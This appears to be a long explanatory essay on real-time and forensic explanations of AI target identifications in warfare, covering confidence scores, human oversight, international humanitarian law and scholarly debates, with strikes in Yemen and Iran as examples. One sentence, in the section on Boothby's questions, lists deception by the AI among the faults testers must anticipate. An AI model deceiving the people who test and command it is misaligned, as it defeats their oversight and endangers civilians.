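# Real-Time and Forensic Explanations of AI Targeting Decisions

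## Explanations of AI target identifications and the people who ask for them

Armed forces use machine learning to find and label people and vehicles in video, radar images and other sensor data. An explanation of such an identification is information about why the system produced it. A real-time explanation is for a person who must still decide whether to attack and may want the information within seconds. Investigators, lawyers and engineers may instead piece together a forensic explanation, perhaps months later, to learn why an attack hit the wrong people. Both groups can use the same facts about a model, though rarely in the same form, and writers on military AI disagree about which group's needs should come first.

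The research field behind both is explainable AI (XAI). Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, describes it as a growing body of work on making artificial systems understandable to the people with a stake in them, and says military systems are among those that need it.

### From sensor data to a label and a score

A recognition model is a machine-learning model that labels objects or people in sensor data and gives each label a score. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, divides recognition into two stages. Detection finds the regions of a large image that may contain a target. Classification then assigns each region a category, which can be as specific as "oil tanker".

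The classifier takes in an image as an array of numbers and, through layers of arithmetic, computes one raw value for each category on a fixed list. A common last step, the softmax function, converts the raw values into scores between 0 and 1. If category *i* has the raw value *z*ᵢ, its score is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all the categories. Raw values of 2, 1 and 0 become scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the scores must add up to 1, an object that belongs to none of the categories still gets a score for each one, and one of those scores may be high. Other designs score each category separately, but they too can score only the categories on the list.

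A model's list of classes limits how much its labels can help an operator. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available models on a military dataset and merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single "vehicle" class so that it could include models trained on civilian data. This was reasonable for the test, but a model with that list could label every vehicle in a scene correctly without helping an operator tell a bus from a tank.

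Someone must also set the threshold, which is the minimum score to act on. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example from a civilian tool. Suppose the averaged scores for a detection are 78% parking, 15% non-parking, 5% car and 2% construction site. The tool labels the detection as parking if the threshold is below 78%, and otherwise flags it for a test engineer to check. The default threshold is 70%, and users can change it to gain accuracy or save time. Targeting involves a similar trade-off with much worse consequences, because a low threshold shows the operator more false alarms and a high one hides more real targets.

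A score of 0.78 means a 78% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated, so that about 78 of every 100 objects with that score really belong to the category. Calibration can fail when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of this problem on roads. Oksuz and colleagues tuned a detector's thresholds on one collection of street images and tested it on another, where most of its errors were missed objects. Kuzucu and colleagues found that correcting a detector's scores improved calibration in fog, but the detector still got worse at locating objects in the image. Both sets of thresholds came from familiar conditions, so neither guarantees a miss rate in unfamiliar ones. Applying these findings to battlefields is an inference, but a recognition model in a new theatre of war would probably have the same problem.

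### From the score to a person

A score usually reaches a commander through a decision-support system, software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the approval to a person. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence think tank, describes the best-known American example, Palantir's Maven Smart System. The platform brings data from many sources onto one screen. Its AI tools help combine intelligence, spot and track objects and people, draft and rank courses of action, match weapons to targets, estimate collateral damage and assess a strike afterward.

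The recognition model's label is only one of several inputs to the recommendation an operator sees, and a mistake may come from one of the others. RUSI tentatively attributes the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 civilians, to faulty historical data. If that is right, even a perfect explanation of an image label would not have exposed the error.

A person who approves an AI system's proposals does not control the whole decision. Michael (2021) points out in *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution* that a system which only proposes options still determines which options the person considers and which arguments come with them. The person may never think of an option the system leaves out.

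By contrast, once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. This is the common usage of the term, but its boundaries are imprecise. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that policymakers and machine-learning researchers poorly distinguish conventional autonomous weapons from newer AI-powered ones, and that existing treaties do not distinguish them at all.

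Human oversight of a targeting system takes one of three forms. With a human in the loop, a person validates every output before anything happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, compares this supervisor to a pilot who receives an alert from the autopilot. With a human off the loop, nobody can approve or stop the individual attack. A real-time explanation requires a person to receive it, so for an off-the-loop weapon the only explanations available are forensic ones and whatever the commander learned about the weapon before activating it.

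### What an explanation adds to a score

A score shows how strongly the model favours a label but not why. An explanation is supposed to show which parts of the image, or which resemblance to past examples, produced that score.

How much an explanation must supply is open to argument. Phillips and Przybocki (2020), who work on face and speaker recognition at the US standards institute NIST, start with a very low requirement in *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*. Their basic principle is that evidence must accompany a decision, and even a confidence score could count. Their other principles are harder to meet. The user must understand the explanation and be able to do their job with it, the explanation must accurately describe how the system reached its output, and the system should give answers only under the conditions for which its makers designed and tested it.

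An explanation can be accurate even when the system's answer is wrong, and in that case Phillips and Przybocki want it to show how the system went wrong. An explanation can also be plausible but false when the answer is right. For example, it might cite an object's size and four wheels as the reason for the label "car" when the model had actually matched the object to a car in its training images. Researchers use the word faithfulness for how accurately an explanation reports what determined the output. A hurried reader can judge whether an explanation is plausible but has no quick way to judge whether it is faithful.

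A person may not understand an explanation even when it is faithful. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) reserve "explanation" for the information a system provides and "interpretation" for the understanding a person gains from it. An analyst and a judge could interpret the same explanation differently, or not understand it at all.

Explanations also differ in scope. CERRE calls an explanation of one output local and an explanation of the whole system global. A local explanation might cover why the system misclassified a particular image. A global explanation covers how the developers trained the system, where it is weak and which uses they approved. CERRE compares it to the leaflet that comes with a medicine. An operator might learn from a global explanation that the model often confuses two types of truck, and from a local one that it relied on the long shape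 on the back of this truck.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute, draws a similar distinction. It treats military AI as predictable if the system does what people expect and understandable if it does so for intelligible reasons. Long testing can make a system predictable even to people who could not explain any of its outputs.

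### Six roles

In work sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, Tomsett and colleagues argue that anyone asking whether a system is interpretable should also ask to whom. They define six roles that people can have in relation to a machine-learning system. In one of their scenarios, a military operation to kill or capture a target, a system helps to find and recognise the target, a commander gives the order to engage, and a tribunal may later scrutinise that order.

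| Role | In the military scenario | What the person wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | Staff of the coalition's militaries and their contractors | How to make the system perform better |
| Operators | Military analysts | Whether they gave the system the right input, and what to pass on to the commander |
| Executors | The mission commander | Whether to give the order, given the likely success, casualties and collateral damage |
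| Decision-subjects | The target, or whoever the system identified as the target | Why the commander chose them, or how to avoid detection |
| Data-subjects | Other individuals of interest and their known associates | How the system uses data about them |
| Examiners | Tribunal jurors | Why the system gave its past outputs, and what it would have done with different inputs |

One person can hold several roles. In a small unit, the analyst who reads the screen may also give the approval, making them both operator and executor. Examiners include investigators, who look at an attack after it has happened, and people who test a system before deployment.

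The goals conflict, most sharply in the row for decision-subjects. An enemy fighter who learned how the system recognises people would use the knowledge to avoid being shot, and Tomsett and colleagues leave readers to work out how this conflicts with the commander's goals. The role also covers people whom the system identified by mistake. Their families would have a different reason for asking, but the secrecy that keeps the explanation from the fighter also denies it to them.

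### The time available

The explanation a person needs depends on the situation as well as their role. CERRE distinguishes four operational contexts, though it admits that this is an oversimplification. During design and testing, experts study the system without short deadlines. A human in the loop has very little time to evaluate each output before acting on it. A human on the loop also has very little time, and needs only the critical information that shows whether the system is working properly or whether to press the stop button. In a later challenge or investigation, people have more time and can go into detail. CERRE drew these contexts from European civil law and from cases such as face matches and money-laundering alerts, but all four have obvious military counterparts.

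Phillips and Przybocki plot the response time a person has against the detail that person needs, on a chart they call a dance floor. A police officer in the middle of an active crime uses a face match to decide whether to bring a suspect in for questioning, and needs only minimal support for the match. A detective who is building a case needs enough to justify an arrest. A jury needs more, in lay terms, about how the system performs in similar and dissimilar situations. A convict preparing an appeal may want to dissect the smallest details. (The chart puts the jury on the side of quick responses, which is odd for a trial. The contrast in detail is the useful part.)

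A targeting operator has roughly as much time to consider an explanation as the officer does, and a war-crimes tribunal has roughly as much as the jury, but the stakes are different. An officer can manage with a limited explanation partly because questioning the wrong suspect is a recoverable mistake, while approving the wrong target is not. A large part of the dispute over real-time explanation is whether the operator therefore needs more explanation than there is time for.

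Michael finds two faults in late explanations. They may come too late for anyone to intervene before the harm happens. A reviewer may also accept a weak justification, perhaps unconsciously, to avoid admitting that the decision was bad.

The two kinds of explanation can share material, though. Phillips and Przybocki want systems to generate an explanation at the moment of the decision even if nobody reads it until later, as when a company phone stores the reasons for a face unlock in case of a security audit. Tomsett and colleagues add that if a system generates its explanation afterward, the result should be identical to the one it gave at the time. An investigator has good reason to insist on this, because a newer and better explanation might clarify the model's behaviour but would not show what the operator had on the screen.

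### Three kinds of review, and the law behind them

Militaries and outsiders examine attacks for different purposes. An after-action review is a structured discussion that a unit holds after an operation to learn from it, without assigning legal fault. A civilian-harm assessment is meant to establish whether an attack killed or injured civilians, and how many. A criminal investigation is meant to determine whether a particular person committed a crime.

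The three need different evidence. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes, records a June 2017 assessment by the US-led Coalition of an allegation from near Al Tabqah in Syria. The Coalition had reviewed the available information and strike video and found too little evidence to conclude that one of its strikes had "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. In Yemen, the Saudi-led coalition's assessment team examined mission schedules, post-mission reports and satellite images, according to Arab News' *JIAT addresses allegations that coalition forces targeted temple, clinic in Yemen*. Reviewers can establish who died without knowing why a model produced a label, but they need people to report what they saw. Airwars found that self-reporting by pilots, operators and analysts had revealed more than half of the civilian-casualty events that the United States acknowledged.

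A criminal investigation must examine a person's state of mind. According to Human Rights Watch (2016), deliberate or indiscriminate attacks on civilians are serious violations of the laws of war, and are war crimes when committed intentionally or recklessly. An explanation of the model's output is therefore relevant mainly as evidence about a person, such as whether the operator ignored a warning.

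International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the conduct of armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Its rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm.

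A recognition model's label is relevant mainly to distinction and the duty to verify, and a correct label does not by itself make an attack lawful. In October 2016 the Saudi-led coalition bombed a security building in Yemen where the Houthis, the armed movement it was fighting, had based military personnel and gun trucks. Human Rights Watch accepted that this use made the building a legitimate military target. But the building was also a jail holding about 100 detainees, many of whom died, and the organisation concluded that the attack appeared unlawfully disproportionate.

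### The drilling truck

In a hypothetical case, a recognition model labels a vehicle as a missile launcher with a score of 0.91. The threshold is 0.85, so the decision-support system recommends the vehicle as a target. The operator approves the attack after 20 seconds, but the vehicle is actually a well-drilling truck. The attack is a targeting error, which means an attack on a person or object that the attacker would not have chosen if it had known the facts.

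On 10 September 2016, Saudi-led coalition aircraft bombed a water-drilling site at Arhab in northern Yemen. According to TRT World's *Saudi-led air strikes kill 21 in northern Yemen* (2016), which drew on Reuters, residents said the pilots had apparently mistaken the drilling machine for a rocket launcher. That is plausible, since a drilling truck carries a long mast on a heavy chassis. But a coalition spokesman said only that all strikes in the area were aimed at Houthi positions, so the mistake remains the residents' inference. Human Rights Watch visited the site, found no evidence of military activity, and cites a United Nations count of at least 31 civilians dead and 42 wounded. Neither TRT World nor Human Rights Watch mentions AI.

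Even a complete account of why someone mistook a drill for a launcher at Arhab would not explain the later attacks on a crowd of villagers. The first strike came before dawn and killed six people near a workers' shelter. At about nine in the morning, after villagers had come to collect the bodies, planes returned and bombed the area at least 12 more times.

In the invented case, three people would ask about the same 0.91:

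- The operator has 20 seconds. What in the image points to a launcher? Does anything point the other way, and what was the next most likely label? Does this model often confuse launchers with other trucks? Does a second source confirm the identification? Is there time to wait for a better view?
- The investigator arrives afterward. What exactly did the screen show, and for how long? Which model version and settings were running? Who chose 0.85, and on what evidence? Did anyone already know that the model mislabelled drilling trucks, and did that knowledge reach the operator? Could the operator have checked further or refused?
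- The engineer wants to prevent the next error. Did the training data contain any drilling trucks, and under what label? Does the recorded input, run again through the same model, reproduce the 0.91? Would the score fall if the mast were out of view? How many other civilian vehicles score above 0.85? Would new training data solve the problem, or does the category list need to change?

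## The view that whoever approves an attack must first understand the recommendation

One response to the drilling-truck case is that the operator should never have approved the attack. The operator knew the label and the score but not why the model had produced them, and on this view nobody can make a lawful judgment from that alone. An operator should therefore not act on a recommendation without first receiving an explanation of it.

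The aim of explaining AI to its military users goes back at least to 2016, when DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI. According to the programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the purpose was to enable future soldiers to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI partners. Early AI systems reasoned by logical steps over symbols that people could more or less read, so a record of the steps could also serve as an explanation. The call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), noted that machine-learning systems performed better but lacked this advantage because they form their own internal representations.

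DARPA aimed from the start to serve the end user, and its call gave two examples. An intelligence analyst needs to know why an algorithm recommends looking into some activity. A test operator needs to know why an autonomous system acts as it does, in order to decide how to use it in future missions. Both have time to read an explanation, unlike someone who has only 20 seconds to approve an attack.

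### Sullivan's argument from the law of targeting

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, applies the demand to attacks themselves in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). He argues that under IHL, whether an attack was lawful often depends on whether the attacker's explanation for it holds up. A commander who cannot say why a system recommended a target can offer little explanation for attacking it.

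Sullivan names three sources of opacity. Militaries keep their systems secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to follow them, and neural networks process information differently from how people think. He considers the last the most serious. A network may carry out millions of operations to produce one output, and even someone who could trace them all would not find anything a person would recognise as a reason. He then examines the main targeting rules one by one.

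*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) locates the basic rule of distinction in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. Sullivan thinks AI has its greatest promise in applying this rule and may often identify targets more accurately than people do. He has doubts about its use on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, whom an attacker may target because of what they are doing. International law has no agreed definition of direct participation, and a US naval handbook tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available. A man digging beside a road could be burying a bomb or mending a pipe. A commander who sees only the word "hostile" and a score of 0.91 does not know which facts the label depends on, and so can hardly make an honest determination.

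**Proportionality.** Sullivan accepts that AI may estimate the expected harm to civilians very accurately. The military advantage that must be weighed against that harm is harder to estimate because it changes with the course of the war. A bridge worth destroying on Monday may be worth keeping on Thursday if the attacker's own troops need to cross it. He cites Germany's position that no abstract calculation of military advantage is possible, and Canada's requirement that the commander hold an "honest and reasonable expectation" about what the attack will contribute. If a system weighs harm against advantage internally and returns only a recommendation, the commander has lost control of the judgment. Sullivan adds that nobody can check such an assessment in real time, and that checking it is "only marginally easier after-the-fact".

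He offers no evidence for this last claim, and how true it is probably depends on the system's design. The legal test is what the attacker expected beforehand, so an investigator can't apply it just by counting the dead. If the system returned only a verdict, the investigator has no record of what was expected. If it recorded an estimate of 12 civilian deaths and a separate statement of the advantage, the investigator could ask whether the estimate was reasonable and whether the advantage justified that many expected deaths. The commander could have asked the same questions before the attack. Both would need to see the estimate and the advantage separately, but neither would need to understand the network.

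A more basic reply is that a commander should not take a proportionality verdict from a machine at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, though they may use decision-support tools. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) describes a trend in the other direction, in which military AI makes the vaguer parts of targeting law more mechanical and objective. A machine's verdict might be easier to review than a commander's intuition if it followed a formula that people wrote, but not if it relied on a weighting that a network learned from data.

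The precautions required by Article 57 of the Protocol include doing everything feasible to verify the target and taking constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. Sullivan argues that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it. Constant care requires awareness of the situation as it changes, and a commander who does not know what a recommendation depends on cannot tell when it is out of date. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a work on moral responsibility in teams of people and AI systems, argues for a stricter standard, under which a person would need to audit the AI's steps and reasoning to vouch for its output.

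Sullivan's account of neural networks creates a difficulty for his conclusion. If they differ from human thought as deeply as he says, no explanation will make them intelligible, and requiring one would mean using simpler models or none. Simpler models may also make more mistakes. Sullivan describes the common belief that better-performing models tend to be harder to explain, and doubts that it always holds. Where it does hold, a commander would be legally required to choose the system that misidentifies more civilians because it gives better reasons. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal analysis of opaque weapons, accepts some loss of performance in exchange for transparency. It acknowledges that this is counterintuitive if better performance would save more lives, and does not settle how to balance the two.

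### Boothby's questions

William Boothby, a retired air commodore and former deputy director of legal services for Britain's Royal Air Force, is less certain what the law requires. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (June 2026), he sets out ten linked questions, three of which matter most for the operator.

He asks whether good test results can stand in for an explanation. He worries that a system may reach the right answers for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. Suppose a model correctly labels 990 of 1,000 test vehicles, but every launcher in the test images stands on bare ground. The model may have learned to recognise the ground. If so, it would mistake a drilling truck on bare ground for a launcher, and more test images of the same kind would not reveal the fault. Testers also cannot cover every case. *Algorithmic fog of war*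 cites the computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Kim, who argue that nobody can list all the situations in which a complex system might fail.

Still, tests can provide an error rate, which an explanation of one output cannot. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set different thresholds for different uses. He suggests that a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten on a scale of zero to ten, but he does not say how to measure trustworthiness.

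Linking several AI systems could make the combined system impossible for anyone to understand. *Algorithmic fog of war* supports this concern by noting that a system can be opaque as a whole even if people can interpret each model inside it. In the drilling-truck case, one model might label the vehicle and another rank it against other targets. An explanation of the ranking might list the launcher's range and its distance from friendly troops. Even if every item were accurate, the operator would not learn that the label "launcher" was in doubt.

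The strongest objection to Sullivan's position is that commanders have traditionally been entitled to assume that the systems issued to them are lawful. A state should not acquire weapons that break the law that applies to it, so its commanders can trust the weapons it issues. Boothby suggests that commanders may also assume they can lawfully use an AI system, including one that only supports human decisions, within the limits set out in its documentation. This assumption would cover explainability as well as other factors.

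If he is right, a commander does not need to reconsider explainability before every attack, because the state should have settled the question in the weapon review, the legal assessment that Article 36 of the Protocol requires for new weapons. That work then falls to the reviewers and the testers who advise them. According to Boothby, the testers must reproduce the kinds of data and tasks that the system will meet in operations. They need a complete list of what can make it malfunction, including bias, hacking, corrupted software, misread instructions and deception by the AI. They must also find out whether the system will reliably warn the operator when it is not working as designed. This is a lot to ask, and the demand for a complete list conflicts with Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument.

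The assumption applies only to the system, not to the target. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists the review of new weapons separately from the duties that apply to each attack, and passing the review does not fulfil those duties. A commander with a lawful missile must still check the target. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* makes a similar point about Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel has reportedly used to find targets in Gaza. Both could in principle pass an Article 36 review, and the problem lies more in how the military uses them.

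It is also unclear whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. Natali Gbele, a legal researcher at LMU Munich, notes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that lawyers have debated whether such systems count as a means or method of warfare. If they do not, the treaty does not require the review that Boothby relies on. Gbele would leave more of the burden with commanders, who she says must assess the reliability of the AI system as well as verify the target. But a commander in the field cannot retest a model. In practice, commanders could read its error rates and known weaknesses and check that the planned use falls within the limits of the review, but they would still not know why it labelled this truck a launcher.

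### Verifying the target without understanding the model

Article 57 requires the attacker to verify the target. According to *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), a post on the ICRC's blog, military rules of engagement similarly require positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the proposed target is legitimate. These requirements imply a duty to understand the model only if the attacker has no other good way to verify the target.

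Sullivan makes this premise look more natural than it is, because he treats the information behind a recommendation and the way the system weighed it as one thing. A commander can have the information without the weighing. They can watch the video, see when the satellite took an image, and read the intercepted message, all without knowing anything about the network. An article in *JUSTICE* describes the practice of the Israel Defense Forces in roughly these terms: the commander starts from the sensor data, the image timestamps and the intercepts, and then applies professional discretion. (Press accounts of Lavender describe a much thinner check.)

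Commanders also relied on other people's conclusions long before AI. Voss, in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, describes how decision-makers use intelligence to judge whether something is a military objective, whether an attack is proportionate and which precautions to take. Nobody expects a commander to know what happened in an analyst's brain. Boothby sees a difference, because people can identify, understand and learn from a human error but may not be able to do the same with an AI error. That is a serious concern for learning from mistakes, but before an attack, a commander who questions an analyst mostly wants to know what the analyst saw, and a system can provide the equivalent by displaying its sources.

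In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Renato Wolf (2025), a legal scholar in Australia, describes two ways for an operator to detect that an AI system has wrongly classified a civilian as a target. The operator can review the data the system used, either retracing how it reached its result or simply asking whether the result looks right. Alternatively, the operator can check a feature that the system has not used. Wolf thinks a full retracing is unlikely to succeed, particularly in the time that military operations allow.

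Checking a new feature can reduce mistakes even if nobody explains the model. In an invented example, a model recommends 1,000 vehicles as launchers, of which 900 are launchers and 100 are other trucks. A team on the ground then looks at each one, confirming 95% of the real launchers and wrongly confirming 10% of the other trucks. That leaves 855 launchers and 10 other trucks, so the share of mistakes falls from 10% to about 1.2%.

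Now suppose the second source is another camera, which sees the same long mast from the same side and wrongly confirms 90 of the 100 trucks. That leaves 855 launchers and 90 other trucks, so the share of mistakes is still 9.5%. The second source is valuable only if it tends not to make the same errors as the first. The operator therefore does need to know which sources the system has already used. This can be difficult when a system combines many of them. *Bad, mad, and cooked* predicts that targeting AI will fuse several kinds of data, including some that humans can't perceive, such as infrared. The recommendation may already rely on the "second" sensor. But a list of inputs is much easier to provide than an account of the model's reasoning.

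The strike on the school in Minab suggests that a check of this kind can matter more than an explanation. Citing the New York Times, Gbele reports that internal US investigations also attributed the mistake to old data and not to the technology, though it is unknown whether AI contributed. Journalists later identified the building as civilian from public sources, so a check before the strike was apparently feasible. An explanation that gave the old record as the reason would have been faithful but would have repeated the mistake. Seeing the record's date might have prompted someone to look again.

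The word "feasible" also limits the demand for explanations. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay or missed targets. Halving the errors of a system that is wrong about two targets in ten spares many more people than halving those of a system that is wrong about one in 100, so the same precaution may be compulsory for the first system and optional for the second. Since an explanation is a precaution, the law would require it where it catches enough errors to justify the time it takes. Determining whether it does requires empirical evidence, not just the text of Article 57.

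### When there is no independent evidence

The case for explanation is much stronger when a second look would show nothing new. The clearest example is a fighter without a uniform. Wolf distinguishes the facts that make someone a lawful target from proxies, which are signs that tend to accompany those facts. In a conventional war, a uniform is a very good proxy for membership of an army. Members of many armed groups do not wear one, so a system has to combine signs that are weak on their own. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten of a system's chosen signs has a 90% chance of being a lawful target, and one who shows nine might have an 80% or 75% chance, depending on which sign is missing.

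He applies this to an account of Lavender by +972 Magazine, whose accuracy is in dispute. According to the magazine, the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Signs reportedly included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address. The operator reportedly checked only that the person was male. Sex is a new feature in Wolf's sense, but checking it does not protect civilian men. Watching the house by drone would not help much either, since a fighter at home looks like anyone else at home.

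Here an explanation might prevent a wrongful killing. An operator who learned that a man's rating depended on his changes of address could ask whether bombing had driven him from one shelter to another. Footage from a second camera would not prompt that question. But the explanation would have to reflect accurately how the system produced the rating. Wolf expects real systems to use more signs than his example does and to combine them in far more complex ways. A short list of reasons could easily leave out the one that mattered.

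Independent evidence can also be missing for more ordinary reasons. The target may be about to move, the enemy may be jamming communications, or every available source may draw on the same old record. Sensors also cannot detect military advantage. An operator with neither a second source nor a usable explanation has only the system's error rate to judge by, and can choose not to attack. Wolf argues that if the rate of wrongly identified civilians is extremely high and operators do not correct it, the attacks may be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. He leaves open what probability is high enough to treat someone as a target, though at 90%, one in ten of the people attacked would be a civilian.

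## The view that explanations help engineers and that operators need training and predictable systems

In his 2024 article *Explainable AI in the Military Domain*, Nathan Wood argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who build and repair a system. He thinks operators need long training on a system whose behaviour they can predict, and that they can use it well without knowing the reasons for its outputs.

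### Who would read the explanation

Wood points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI that needs explaining. Another of his articles, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), describes anti-radiation missiles, which attack radar stations and jammers. Such a missile generally cannot distinguish a civilian transmitter from a military one. It locks onto the strongest radio source in its search area, so anyone who knows this rule knows why it struck its target.

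Other weapons rely on opaque AI, but when the human is off the loop, an explanation can only help an engineer correct a fault after the mission.

A person in or on the loop could read the explanation in time, but Wood argues that a short explanation leaves out factors that may have decided the output, and that an operator would need an engineer's knowledge to understand a full one. For the drilling truck, "long mast on a heavy chassis" would be true but would fit a launcher equally well. A full account of how the network combined thousands of image features might contain the error, but the operator could not find it.

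An incomplete explanation can still be useful if it includes whatever would change the operator's mind. One line stating that the training data contained no drilling trucks might have been enough. But someone would have had to know beforehand to show that line, and developers who knew could have added drilling trucks to the data.

Wood also warns that plain-language explanations may make it seem that anyone can operate the system, so a short-staffed unit might give the job to someone with a day's instruction. Reading the explanations may also become a formality that replaces training. An operator could tick a box and be recorded as having considered the reasons, even without being able to judge them.

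### The husky and the flute

Wood argues that an explanation can look sound without informing the reader, and illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The example uses saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image by their estimated influence on a model's output. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog. They look essentially the same, although one presents the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute.

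The husky map shows only which parts of the image the network used, not how it used them. Someone who saw only this map would probably still find it convincing, because the label is right and the colours fall on the dog. Rudin criticises researchers for demonstrating their methods with maps for the correct label alone. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, so they can look alike for every label, even when the model is always wrong.

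A saliency map for the drilling truck would probably highlight the mast. That could make matters worse, because an operator expects to see a mast on a launcher. If the operator asked for a second map, for the label "crane", the two might look the same, and neither would show what the vehicle was. This would be worth knowing, but finding it out takes time and some understanding of how the maps work.

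An engineer can do more with the same maps. Suppose the maps for several hundred launchers all highlight the bare ground under the vehicle. The engineer can edit out the ground, run the images again and see whether the scores fall. A drop would confirm a real fault, while a false lead would waste only an afternoon. This fits a finding by Bhatt and colleagues, cited in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), that engineers use explanation tools mainly for debugging and model development.

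Rudin is less confident that explanations help engineers. She argues that an explanation that completely matched the model's computation would be the model itself, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An engineer with a faulty model and a faulty explanation has two things to troubleshoot. She would rather build models that people can read directly. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she and her colleagues found that algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, but their predictions improved significantly once they could interpret the results and correct the data.

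That supports Wood's claim that engineers benefit from understanding a model, though the grid data were inspection records and trouble tickets. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning performs much better in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She thinks developers can still build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. If she is right, operators might one day get reasons that are faithful by design, and the husky example would not count against them.

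### Handlers and their dogs

As an alternative, Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes close human–machine teaming, in which the same people train with a system, operate it and help to correct it. Wood models this on military working dogs. A handler cannot see why a dog acts as it does and does not need to. Over months, the handler develops a feel for the dog and a sense of when it is likely to misbehave. Wood wants armed forces to regard people who work with opaque AI as "handlers" too, because "users" suggests a tool that always does the same thing.

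While the system is still in training, handlers should find out what data it learns from, watch its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field they judge whether the conditions suit the system, and call off a strike if not. Afterwards they help technicians find out what went wrong, and have a say in any retraining. Wood also holds handlers responsible for what the system does, just as a dog's handler is responsible for the decision to take off the muzzle.

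All this is meant to help the handler predict what the system will do next, which is different from explaining an output it has already produced. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood argues that predictability depends on who is predicting, just as a dog's owner can foresee behaviour that would surprise a stranger. He therefore asks whether a system is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user. An anti-radiation missile fired near a civilian transmitter will "predictably misbehave", and the fault lies with whoever fired it there.

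How much training can help depends on whether operators can learn the pattern of a system's errors. Suppose a model mislabels 40 out of 1,000 vehicles. If all 40 are among the 100 vehicles that carry a mast, an operator who has learned this can check those 100 carefully and spend little time on the rest. If the 40 errors follow no visible pattern, even an experienced operator knows only that about one label in 25 is wrong. Neural networks don't always fail in patterns that people can learn, however long an operator works with the system.

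Wood admits that dogs and machines differ in several ways. A network can spread one mistake across many weapons at once. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while AI systems fail because of bad data, programming errors or enemy jamming, so handlers must look for different signs. People can also become too attached to machines. Wood cites a news report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

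More damagingly, Wood concedes in a footnote that trust that comes from familiarity may not translate directly into predictability, and that pet owners are not always good at predicting what their animals will do. He adds that some technical knowledge is necessary. Without it, familiarity could lead an operator to trust the system more without getting any better at spotting its errors. Unlike a dog, a model can also change overnight. After a software update, it may make new mistakes in places where the operator has learned to rely on it.

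The comparison also suits some systems better than others. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI often do not apply to another, and the same is probably true of remedies. A dog handler works with one dog, whereas Palantir's MetaConstellation, one of the decision-support systems they describe, uses separate models to analyse satellite images, radar data and social media posts. A person could get to know a single drone's recognition model fairly well, but would find it much harder to get to know a platform that combines several models.

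### Whether people are a good standard

One of Wood's arguments is that people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds, so trust cannot depend on transparency. In *I, Black Box* (2019), Molly Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross and an army reserve lawyer, agrees that people cannot see into each other's minds, but she considers this a defect that explainable AI might avoid. She describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographs and were then asked to explain their choice. Sometimes, before they explained it, the experimenter secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected. Only 25% noticed, and the others readily explained a choice they had not made.

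She also gives an example that counts against relying on gut feelings. In 2011, American soldiers in Afghanistan mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men, at least one of them armed, building a fighting position, and their commander authorised an air attack. The soldiers had been attacked in that area every day of the previous week, and Kovite suggests that this experience led them to see danger where there was none. They were familiar with a place rather than a machine, but Wood's handlers would be relying on the same kind of intuition.

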